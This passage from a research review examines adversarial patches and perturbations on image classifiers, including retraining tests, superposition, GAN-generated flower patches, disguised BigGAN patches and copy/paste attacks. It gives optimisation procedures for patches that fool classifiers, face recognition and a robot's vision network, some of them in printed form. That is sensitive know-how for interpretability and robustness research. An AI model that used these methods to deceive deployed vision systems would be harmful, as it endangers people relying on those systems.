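*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this for patches, though its aim is defence. For each class, the method collects images that the network assigns to it and splits the network's activations into recurring components, called concepts. It ranks the concepts by their influence on the prediction. For a new image, it takes the two most influential concepts for the *predicted* class, finds the 5% of pixels where each is most active, and blurs them.

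If a patch activates the main concepts of the class the network wrongly predicts, blurring the regions where those concepts are active should remove the attack. On ResNet-50 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this blurring restored the original prediction for 94–96% of successfully attacked images, with patches covering 1–3% of the image. It also left 97.9% of predictions on clean images correct, so it does not simply destroy whatever the network had recognized.

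This suggests that patches activate some of the same internal components as genuine images of the wrong class. It is the best evidence of class features among these studies, but indirect. Mehrotra and colleagues do not say what the concepts depict or how often the blurred pixels lay on the patch, and they concede that the method may blur pixels beside it. They also did not test the concepts of an unrelated class as a control. If a patch produces very long feature vectors, it might activate nearly every concept at its position, and blurring guided by any of them would then work. They also count any local change that alters the label as an attack, so the result is not specific to universal patches.

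### A patch feature in a robot's network

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a sparse autoencoder on data without patches. This second network breaks activations down into at least as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then switched a universal patch on and off during simulated tasks and chose the feature whose activity most consistently tracked the patch's presence.

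Suppressing that feature whenever a separate detector reported a patch raised one model's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times per task. The gains in the other three main tests were at most 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise for 500 trials. With no attack, suppressing the feature all the time cut the same model's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%. The model therefore seems to use the feature in normal operation, and the patch activates it rather than creating a new one.

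Horiba and colleagues did not establish what that role is. They selected the feature because its response correlated with the patch's presence. The experiment could not have found features of a target class, because the attack had no target and only pushed the robot's movements away from the correct ones.

The detector appears to respond to an even more general property, busy texture. It flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% with a black one. However, the detector reads an earlier layer and may not rely on the feature that Horiba and colleagues suppressed.

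They also pasted in an ordinary, unoptimized picture of a robot gripper. When it appeared ten times per task, the success rate fell to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% for the optimized patch. For this network, a recognizable object that mattered to the task was more disruptive than a pattern made to cause errors. Brown and colleagues found the reverse with their picture of a toaster, which was less disruptive than their optimized patch.

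## Training new networks on universal perturbations

A pattern can dominate a network's response without containing anything that would help identify its target class in an ordinary photograph. A more direct test for useful class features is to train a new network on such patterns and see whether it can classify clean photographs. The main experiments of this kind used faint perturbations of whole images, not patches.

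### Labels that look wrong

The test comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who used image-specific perturbations. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph and compute a faint perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Label the perturbed photograph with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
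4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on clean photographs with their correct labels.

The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn those quirks and do no better than chance on clean photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random in one version. In the other, they moved every class to the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog".

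| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet classes in nine groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the groups are very unequal in size, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 classes.

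The fixed rule makes the test harder because every training image labeled "frog" visibly shows a dog, so a new network could learn to call dogs frogs. But on clean photographs, the network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the class predicted by the rule only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the animals. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% following the rule.

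Copying the old network improves a new network's accuracy on clean photographs only if the copied features are useful there, so the possibility of copying doesn't undermine the test. The researcher Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from images that an existing network has mislabelled without any attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is the same effect. For example, a mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label learns a cue that does help with frogs.

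### Could visible features have leaked in?

A faint perturbation can't make a dog look like a cat, but it might make the dog look slightly more like one. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a single robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can shift it by 0.1.

With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" are real cats, now at 1.1, and half are dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. The feature therefore predicts the label weakly but in the right direction, and a new network could learn it. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the images labelled "cat" are all dogs at −0.9. The feature then predicts the label strongly in the wrong direction, so learning it would hurt accuracy on clean photographs.

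Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs with random targets and 6.8% with the fixed rule. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network might extract more robust features than a linear one. Goh also compares it with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 63.3% for random targets, so the leakage may be a larger share than the comparison suggests.

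*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers a similar partial explanation, that the perturbations contain human-identifiable features matching the new labels. This leakage could account for some of the accuracy with random targets. It does not explain the 43.7% with the fixed rule well, because the full-strength visible features there point to a different class. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly produced most of that result.

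### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some attacks fool a network just as reliably but contain nothing that another network can learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made such attacks by minimizing

$$L(f, x, c) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $f$ is the network under attack, $c$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct class. The $f_i$ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random initializations. The perturbation has to make $f$ predict the target class while the other ten still predict the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule.

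| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After retraining: correct class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After retraining: class that follows the rule | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images learned to classify dogs as frogs rather than learning from the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some attacks use useful features, not that all do. They add that the result supports their account of why attacks transfer. In the 2019 paper, the network designs that learned most from the perturbed images were also the ones that the original attack fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they transfer almost not at all and the network learned almost nothing from them.

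Both sides are right about this, and it means that fooling a network is not in itself evidence of class content.

Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2026. Networks trained on standard perturbations reached 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Those trained on perturbations built not to transfer reached 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

They also measured how often standard attacks rely on adversarial bugs. They ran each photograph through four copies of the network, before and after the attack, and measured how far the copies' average output moved. They divided this by the usual distance between outputs for clean photographs of the two classes, so a score of 1 corresponds to a real change of class and 0 to no change. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3 on the 0–255 scale, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. At a limit of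 5 the share was 14.5%, and at 8 it was 0.2%. Exploiting bugs evidently takes smaller changes than altering useful features, and attacks with a higher limit almost always alter useful features.

Crawford and colleagues tested only image-specific perturbations, on small images, and universal perturbations behave differently. The usual limits of around 8 or 10 on universal perturbations are therefore not good evidence that they too consist mostly of useful features.

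### Where the class appears in a universal pattern

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds directly. They sorted 60 ImageNet classes into ten groups, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", and trained a ResNet-18 that classified 95.7% of test images correctly. Most of their patterns changed pixel values by an average of about 4 on the 0–255 scale, if the images were the standard 224 by 224 pixels.

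When magnified, the universal patterns contain regions that look like the target class, such as dog and cat heads, outlines of cars, and mushrooms. To test whether these regions make the attack succeed, Park and colleagues cut 64 random crops from each pattern, each 80 by 80 pixels, or about an eighth of the image. They scaled the crops to equal strength where they differed a lot, then added each one on its own to test photographs and measured its attack success rate. The most successful crops also looked most like the target class.

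This is good evidence that a recognizable part can work alone, and that its likeness to the target contributes to the effect. The evidence for the likeness itself is weaker, because the researchers judged it by eye and knew the targets. The unrecognizable parts also contribute. In patterns with a limit on each pixel, the attack success rate fell both when Park and colleagues blanked out the least effective regions and when they replaced those regions with copies of the most effective ones.

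The universal patterns also tolerate shifts. Park and colleagues moved each pattern across the photograph, wrapping it around at the edges. The success rate of image-specific perturbations for "bird" dropped to chance, 10%, once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations still succeeded above chance after much larger shifts, although the optimizer had never shifted them during training.

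### 23.2% against 74.5%

Park and colleagues ran the retraining test with random targets and found that a new network learned less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones, even though universal patterns look more like their classes.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only the photographs on which the universal pattern succeeded and reduced the image-specific training set to match. They also balanced the labels so that a photograph's original class could not be used to predict its new one.

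| Images and limit on the pattern | Image-specific | Universal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet groups, limit on total size | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, limit on each pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total size | 64.3% | 23.3% |

These accuracies are for clean photographs, and chance is 10% in every case. The networks learn something from the universal patterns, but not much. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 built on fixed random features does better, at over 30%.

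Leakage is a more serious worry when there is so little accuracy to explain. When Park and colleagues moved every class to the next one, so that visible features pointed to the wrong class, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. That is still well above chance, so some of the signal must come from non-robust features. They also trained linear classifiers on the relabelled images using features from existing networks. Features from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3%, compared with 36.9% for the network the patterns were made on and 26.4% for a standard VGG16. Park and colleagues conclude that leakage can't explain all of the accuracy, which seems right, but the 22.3% suggests that it could explain a good deal of it.

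Park and colleagues amplified a universal "bird" pattern to see whether an adversarially trained network would eventually respond to it, as it should if the pattern contained robust bird features. The network never did, even when they amplified only the most birdlike crops. They take this to mean that non-robust features can be intelligible to people, for example as a faint bird's head. But such a network should respond to a clear bird's head once it is amplified enough. Perhaps the crops only roughly resemble a bird and people fill in the rest, or perhaps this network needs colours or surroundings that the pattern lacks. The same doubt applies to the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, which adversarially trained networks almost never assigned to their target classes.

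For all ten targets, the universal patterns also transferred less well than image-specific ones, both to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues described failed to transfer and also stopped working after small shifts and rotations of the image, whereas universal patterns survive shifts but still transfer relatively poorly. Placing a patch at random positions during optimization may therefore remove less network-specific content than the bugs' fragility suggests.

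### How many photographs must one pattern serve?

Park and colleagues also made patterns that had to work on 1, 2, 4 or more photographs at once, and retrained a network on each set:

| Photographs per pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy has already fallen to 21.8% at 32 photographs, but birdlike shapes become obvious only at about 64. Most of the loss happens before the pattern looks much like a bird, so the loss can't be a side effect of the pattern turning into a picture of one. The result also counts against the idea that people's ability to identify features explains most of what a new network learns, since networks learn the least from the patterns that people find easiest to identify.

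Making one pattern serve several photographs changes what the pattern contains, as well as how much of it each photograph gets. Park and colleagues tested whether sharing a pattern between two photographs is equivalent to giving each a perturbation of half the size. When they halved the size of the image-specific perturbations, accuracy was 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for full-sized patterns that served two photographs.

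The variety of photographs mattered less. Patterns that only had to work on one group, such as dogs, gave 23.9%, and patterns for one original ImageNet class, such as a breed of terrier, gave 27.1%.

### Why a clearer picture can teach less

A pattern's resemblance to a bird is different from its usefulness for training a network to recognize birds. A person judges resemblance one pattern at a time, whereas the retraining test measures how many clean photographs a network can classify correctly after training on the whole set of patterns.

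Suppose that a network can recognize birds by any of 20 cues, and that each cue appears independently in a fifth of bird photographs. A universal pattern contains strong versions of the two cues that work on the most backgrounds, say a round eye and a beak. A new network that learns only these two cues will find at least one in $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of clean bird photographs. Image-specific perturbations use whichever cues suit each photograph. Each perturbation may look like static, but together they cover all 20 cues. A network that learns all 20 will find at least one in $1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$ of clean bird photographs.

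Some evidence supports this explanation. When Park and colleagues optimized several universal patterns for the same target, the patterns looked alike, and penalizing similarity mostly rearranged the same shapes. But using more patterns, or more varied ones, raised the retrained network's accuracy only a little. This suggests that lack of variety is not the main cause, unless the added patterns still relied on the same few cues.

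Another explanation is that many useful cues work only with a particular photograph, for example by completing a texture that is half present. A universal pattern has to leave out such cues, however informative they are. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that the sharp drop between one photograph and two occurs because the pattern has to interact with different non-robust features in each image. This would also fit the logit correlations, in which the output follows a universal pattern almost regardless of the photograph.

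The two explanations are compatible, but the second seems stronger because it accounts for the drop at just two photographs. The training set still contains many different patterns at that point, so a lack of variety is unlikely to have caused the drop.

### Interference between features

A pattern might also raise the score for "bird" without containing any bird features. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers. The directions that represent different features can't then all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first posted in 2025, express the reading of feature $j$ as

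$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activity, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. If the directions for "wheel" and "wing" are 60 degrees apart, their product is 0.5. A wheel with activity 2 then adds 1 to the reading for "wing", although there is no wing in the image.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on small artificial networks, where they could work out the best attack in advance. The best perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ should be proportional to $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by gradient steps had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions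 as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

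The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether directions in the final layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

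This weakens the inference from transfer to class content, because an attack could fool many networks by exploiting interference they share. But interference explains the retraining results much less well. If perturbations labelled "bird" contained only wheels, a new network would learn that wheels mean "bird" and do badly on clean photographs. Interference between related classes might do less harm, since a cue for one animal may carry some information about another. So interference may well help fool a network, but the 74.5% result for image-specific perturbations requires features that are useful for the target class.

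The two accounts may be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to reproduce 100 input features through a layer of 20 dimensions. Thirty strong features represented robust ones, and 70 weak features represented non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to interfere with one another. However, the weak features were one-thirtieth as strong as the others, so the set-up made this outcome likely, and it is not yet known whether ImageNet networks do the same.

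### Useful on average, and for one kind of training

A non-robust feature that helps on average can still mislead a network on individual photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among clean ImageNet photographs by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on all 50,000 validation images. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of them, as one would expect if non-robust features usually help, but the robust network alone was right on 4.3%.

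Removing fine detail from those 4.3% let the standard network classify 31.8% of them correctly, so the fine detail had apparently been misleading it. Putting a photograph's own fine detail back preserved the error 99.9% of the time. But when that detail was transplanted onto other photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the wrong label transferred in only 0.17% of cases. The fine detail was therefore rarely misleading outside the photograph it came from.

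Some of these photographs are probably borderline cases on which any two networks might disagree. Trimming 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the set and brought 873 others in. The transplant result is more informative because it shows that some natural non-robust cues depend on their surroundings. The second explanation for why networks learn poorly from universal patterns requires this to be true. A universal pattern can't rely on such cues because it must work on photographs that the optimizer has never processed.

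Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question usefulness in another way. They adjusted random noise until a standard network's internal activity matched its activity for a real photograph, which gave them images with mostly non-robust features. They made a robust set in the same way from an adversarially trained network. Then they trained new networks on both sets, with and without labels, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet as a share of what the same training method achieves with natural images:

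| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion model, which learns to remove noise | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, not real features of the images. Their comparison somewhat favours training with labels, because the networks that supplied the features were trained that way. The conclusion gives little reason to doubt that ImageNet classifiers use these features, since those classifiers also learned from labels. But it means that success in a retraining test shows only that a cue helps predict labels, not that it captures what makes something a bird.

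### What a retraining test on patches would need

Ilyas, Nakkiran, Park, Crawford and their colleagues retrained networks on faint changes to whole images. None of these experiments used patches, so they leave open whether a new network could learn a class from patches. A patch changes few pixels but can change them by any amount, which affects a test with patches in two ways.

If a new network trained on patches failed to classify clean photographs, the failure would be hard to interpret. With only one patch for each of ten classes, the network could learn to tell the patches apart by colour alone. It would then classify its training images perfectly but fail on clean photographs, which contain no patch, even if every patch showed a perfect example of its class. The experiment would therefore need hundreds of patches per class, from separate runs of the optimizer and preferably from several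 networks, pasted at random positions and sizes.

It would also need comparison sets of the same size and shape:

- Cut-outs from real photographs of each class would show how much a network can learn from small pasted images at all.
- Discs of random noise, with a fixed collection for each class, should leave accuracy at chance. If they don't, something other than the patches is giving away the labels.
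- Patches optimized to fool one network but not its copies, as in Nakkiran's experiment, would show whether patches can consist of bugs.

Success would be ambiguous too, because a network that learned "toaster" from patches might have used only the features that people can see. To test for other features, researchers could first ask people who don't know the targets to name what each patch shows, and then train a new network only on the patches that nobody could name. If that network still classified clean photographs well above chance, those patches would contain class features that people can't recognize.

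Researchers could also vary the number of photographs each patch has to work on, as Park and colleagues did with faint patterns. If a new network learned more from patches made for a single photograph than from universal ones, then universality would reduce what networks can learn from patches as well as from faint patterns. The gap might be smaller for patches, though, because a patch covers whatever lies beneath it and so can combine less with the photograph's own edges and textures.

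## Flowers and traffic lights as patches

Another way to find out what a patch contains is to limit the images the optimizer can produce. If it can produce only pictures of flowers, for example, it has to build a patch for "pineapple" or "Barack Obama" from petals. Two studies from 2021 imposed such limits by searching inside an image generator instead of among raw pixels. One of them then used its patches to predict which ordinary objects would fool the network.

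### A search that can only draw flowers

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) wanted patches that would not look suspicious. They began by training a generative adversarial network on 945 photographs of flowers. In theirs, a generator turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic flowers.

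The search for a patch then works as follows:

1. Draw 128 random numbers, $z$, and generate a flower from them.
2. Cut away the background and paste the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs.
3. Run the classifier and compute the loss $-\log P_c + \lambda \log P_s$, where $c$ is the target class and $s$ is the correct class.
4. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and move each number in $z$ by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss.
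5. If the flower still fails on too many photographs after 20 steps, start again from new random numbers.

The search changes only $z$ and keeps the weights of both networks fixed. It takes 20 steps of 0.01, so each number in $z$ can move by at most 0.2, which is small compared with the starting values' standard deviation of 1. Each search therefore stays close to the flower it started from, and the method probably works largely because it tries many flowers.

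The finished patches cover 10–20% of the image. Flowers found using only 100 photographs worked on almost all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The attack success rate was 94.1% for "custard apple" on VGG-16 and 94.5% for "artichoke" on Inception v3. On WideResNet50, a wider version of ResNet-50, it was 94.2% for "pineapple" and 95.1% for "conch". When Doan and colleagues printed their patches and filmed them with a phone, the network classified more than 90% of the frames as the target class.

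They also asked 250 people which patches looked natural. The flowers scored 90.0%, compared with 12.0% for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method and 0.4% for LaVAN patches. In a survey of another 250 people, the flowers scored 89.6% and photographs of real flowers scored 97.2%. The researchers did not ask what else people saw in the flowers, so the results don't show whether anyone noticed a pineapple.

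Doan and colleagues report choosing the target classes at random, but the published examples include custard apple, artichoke and pineapple, which all have overlapping scales or segments that look a little like petals. Only about 30 ImageNet classes are fruit, vegetables or flowers, so the chance that at least three of four random classes would come from this group is about 1 in 10,000. The published examples were probably selected, and the search may succeed more easily when the target already resembles a flower. The resemblance is not necessary, since other flower patches made a CIFAR-10 network classify 90.1% of images as "car" and a face-recognition network identify 97.3% as "Barack Obama".

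### Is the flower just covering the object?

A flower that covers about 20% of a photograph could cause errors just by hiding part of the scene. To test this, Doan and colleagues pasted in 256 patches of random colours and 256 real flowers from the generator's training set, all at about the same size.

| Images | No patch | Random colour | Real flower | Optimized flower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
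| ImageNet, 1,000 photographs | 21.1% | 24.9% | 30.5% | 93.6–95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs | 3.2% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 95.8% |
| Faces | 5.3% | 12.9% | 6.0% | 97.3% |

The first three columns of numbers count any wrong answer. The last column counts only answers that match the target class, except for the traffic signs, where the attack had no target.

On ImageNet, real flowers raised the error rate by 9.4 percentage points. Even if every extra error had been "pineapple", the real flowers would have had only a tenth of the optimized flower's success rate. Hiding an object can cause a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why a network gives the same wrong answer for nearly every photograph.

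The position of the flower hardly mattered either. Across nine positions, the "conch" flower's success rate on the full validation set ranged from 91.8% to 96.5%. It did slightly worse in the centre, where it hides the most, than in the lower right corner. These figures do not support Doan and colleagues' suggestion that the flower works better when it covers important features.

The controls rule out covering part of the image as the main explanation, but they don't show which features of the flower cause the misclassification. The control flowers were real photographs, while the successful ones came from a generator, and generated images can contain faint regularities that real photographs lack. Testing random flowers from the same generator would have helped show whether those regularities were responsible. A photograph of a real flower that closely matched the successful one would have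 been more informative, because if it also produced "pineapple", the visible petals would be enough to cause the effect.

One result suggests that the flowers work differently from noise-like patches. Doan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik had trained to resist patches. The network still classified 84.6% of images correctly with LaVAN-type patches for the class "car", but only 13.8% with flowers of the same size for the same class. Doan and colleagues suspect that training against noise-like patches leaves a network vulnerable to changes in natural features. Alternatively, the training may have made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker. That would hinder LaVAN's optimizer, which depends entirely on gradients, more than a search that can also restart from a new flower.

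### Dropping the natural look

Doan and colleagues next stopped searching for a good input and let the optimizer change the generator's weights instead, with new random numbers as input in each round. The generator then no longer has to produce flowers, and its patches become small and noise-like. On VGG-16, such patches succeeded nearly 100% of the time at about 5% of the image, whereas the flowers needed more than 10%. A natural look therefore has a price in area. (It was still much cheaper than the tie-dye disguise, which did far worse than the flowers on the same network.)

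On Inception v3, these patches made the target class the top prediction in 98.1% of cases, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN's patches. The target class reached 90% probability in 72.9% of cases, compared with 28.3% for LaVAN's. Both sets of patches covered 2% of the image and were tested on the same 14 target classes.

If the average over 14 classes is 98.1%, even the worst class must have succeeded at least 73% of the time. So small patches can evidently work for "volcano", "monitor" and "iPod". LaVAN's low scores for these classes may be due more to its optimizer than to any difficulty in recognizing a volcano from a small piece. The optimizer was free to set every pixel, so its constraints didn't prevent it from finding patches as good as these.

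### The disguise terms

Flowers are convenient for an attacker but a poor tool for finding out which features a network associates with a class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau and colleagues used BigGAN, a more versatile generator that can produce pictures of any ImageNet class. They changed the activations in one of its inner layers and slightly changed its input, so that each adjustment altered features of the picture rather than single pixels. They attacked ResNet-50, and their standard patches covered a sixteenth of the photograph.

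The objective adds a penalty to the familiar patch objective:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log P_c(A(p_\delta, x, l, t))\big] + L_{\text{reg}}(p_\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to BigGAN's activations and $p_\delta$ is the patch that results. The penalty has four parts:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(p) = \lambda_1\, TV(p) + \lambda_2\, L_D(p) + \lambda_3\, H(p) + \lambda_4 \log P'_c(p)$$

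- $TV(p)$ is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages static.
- $L_D(p)$ is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as generated, so it favours realistic patches.
- $H(p)$ is the entropy of another classifier's output for the patch on its own. It is low when that classifier is confident, so it favours patches that look like some definite thing.
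- $\log P'_c(p)$ is that classifier's log-probability for the target class, so it penalizes patches that look like the target.

The last three are the disguise terms, and the $\lambda$ values set how much each part counts. For the extra classifier, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used adversarially trained networks because these led to patches that were easier to interpret. They let the optimization determine what each patch looked like.

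The disguises were imperfect. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird), and the network classified it as a crane when given the patch as a full image. But the researchers concede that the crane also had some of a pufferfish's pattern and colouring. Shrinking the patch and pasting it into a photograph may blur the details that make it a crane and leave the pufferfish pattern more prominent.

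### 250 patches per method

They compared seven versions of the method to find out which parts mattered. One used the generator and all three disguise terms, and the others left out one or more of these. Removing all of these gave Brown and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method. For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target when shown alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the network's probability for the target class.

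The pixel-by-pixel patches raised the target's probability least. This is a little surprising, because a pixel-by-pixel optimizer could in principle produce any image that BigGAN can. But the comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because the 250 excluded patches that simply look like their target to the network, and these may well be among the method's most effective.

Two baselines used natural images as patches. Shrunken photographs of the target class gave that class a mean probability of 0.0024, and random patches cut from the centre of such photographs gave it 0.0018. Since the probabilities of the 1,000 classes add up to one, a randomly chosen class gets 0.001 on average. Pasting in a real picture of the target therefore raised its probability by little more than 0.001.

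This comparison is much broader than Brown and colleagues', which used a single picture of a toaster, and it rules out the possibility that their toaster was just unconvincing. It also shows that a patch can do better than a picture of its target even when the network doesn't recognize the target in the patch alone. As with the toaster, though, nobody had selected the baseline photographs for their effect.

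The patches were also somewhat less effective when printed. Of 100 new disguised patches, the researchers printed the ten with the highest mean target probability and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The mean probability of the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so results varied greatly between photographs.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

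A patch may show something recognizable but work for another reason, so Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used what they saw in their patches to predict which natural objects would fool the network. For these experiments they left out the disguise terms. They also optimized each patch on photographs of a single class, such as bees, so these patches were not fully universal.

The clearest example is a patch that makes the network classify bees as flies. A version optimized pixel by pixel contained high-frequency patterns but no coherent objects. The versions from BigGAN contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the edited one as a fly with 97% confidence.

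A copy/paste attack pastes a photograph of a natural object into another photograph to cause a predicted misclassification. It tests an interpretation of a patch better than looking at the patch does, because the prediction can fail, whereas a person who knows the patch's target can nearly always find some feature that seems to explain the result. The traffic light has coloured circles but none of the patch's optimized pixels, so its effect suggests that the faint patterns around the patch's circles were not solely responsible for the misclassification. Knowing what flies look like would not lead anyone to try a traffic light.

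The result supports a fairly narrow conclusion. A traffic light has a dark casing and a row of lamps as well as coloured circles, and any of these could have contributed to the effect. The effect also depends on the original image showing a bee. Patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different from the ones for bees, and the researchers later described the natural objects they tried for that pair as unsuccessful. Coloured circles therefore don't seem to be evidence for "fly" in every setting. They may only shift the classification between two similar insects, especially in a photograph that the network already classified with low confidence.

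The choice of examples may make the effect look more reliable than it is. For each pair of classes, the published pictures show the 6 photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object raised the target's probability most. An object that did nothing in the other 44 could still produce an impressive set. In most cases, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, which a person chose after studying the patches. If 1 in 20 arbitrary objects happened to work, ten attempts would include at least one that worked in $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ of cases.

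The evaluation lacks a comparison with objects that people choose without having seen the patches. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept and call for a more rigorous evaluation.

### A baseball, a whale and a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues had already pasted natural objects into images to check what they had seen in a map of a network's internal activity. To make the map, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and recorded the activity at one random position in each. They arranged these records so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells, and made a feature visualization of the average activity in each cell. They could then compare the cells that supported one class with those that supported another.

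In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark's side seemed to show a shark's teeth and pink mouth as well as the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network classified the photograph as "great white shark" when the ball was small and as "baseball" when it was larger. The same object can be evidence for different classes at different sizes, which is another reason a patch may contain something other than what people see in a large reproduction of it.

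The researchers also tried to turn "snorkel" into "scuba diver" by adding an object matching a round, shiny, metallic shape in the map. The network seemed to use the same features for air tanks as for steam locomotives. To turn "frying pan" into "wok", they added noodles, which lowered the score for "frying pan" less.

Carter and colleagues then pasted ten objects for each pair of classes into 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The classifier assigned about 2 in 5 photographs to the target class, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. These rates include failures, so they are better evidence than the six best photographs of bees. The researchers used patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the image.

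They chose the pairs by hand, though, and report that many comparisons reveal nothing of this kind. They tested only one network, and they note that optimized patches work much more reliably than the pasted objects.

### Letting the network choose the objects

People had to choose the objects in both of these studies. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced that step with a search called SNAFUE. For a given original class and target class, SNAFUE makes patches with BigGAN and records the activity they cause in the network's second-to-last layer. It then picks the 300 of 265,457 natural images that cause the most similar activity. It excludes any image for which the target is among the network's ten most likely classes. Finally, it pastes the remaining images into 50 photographs of the original class and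 keeps the ten images that raise the target's probability most.

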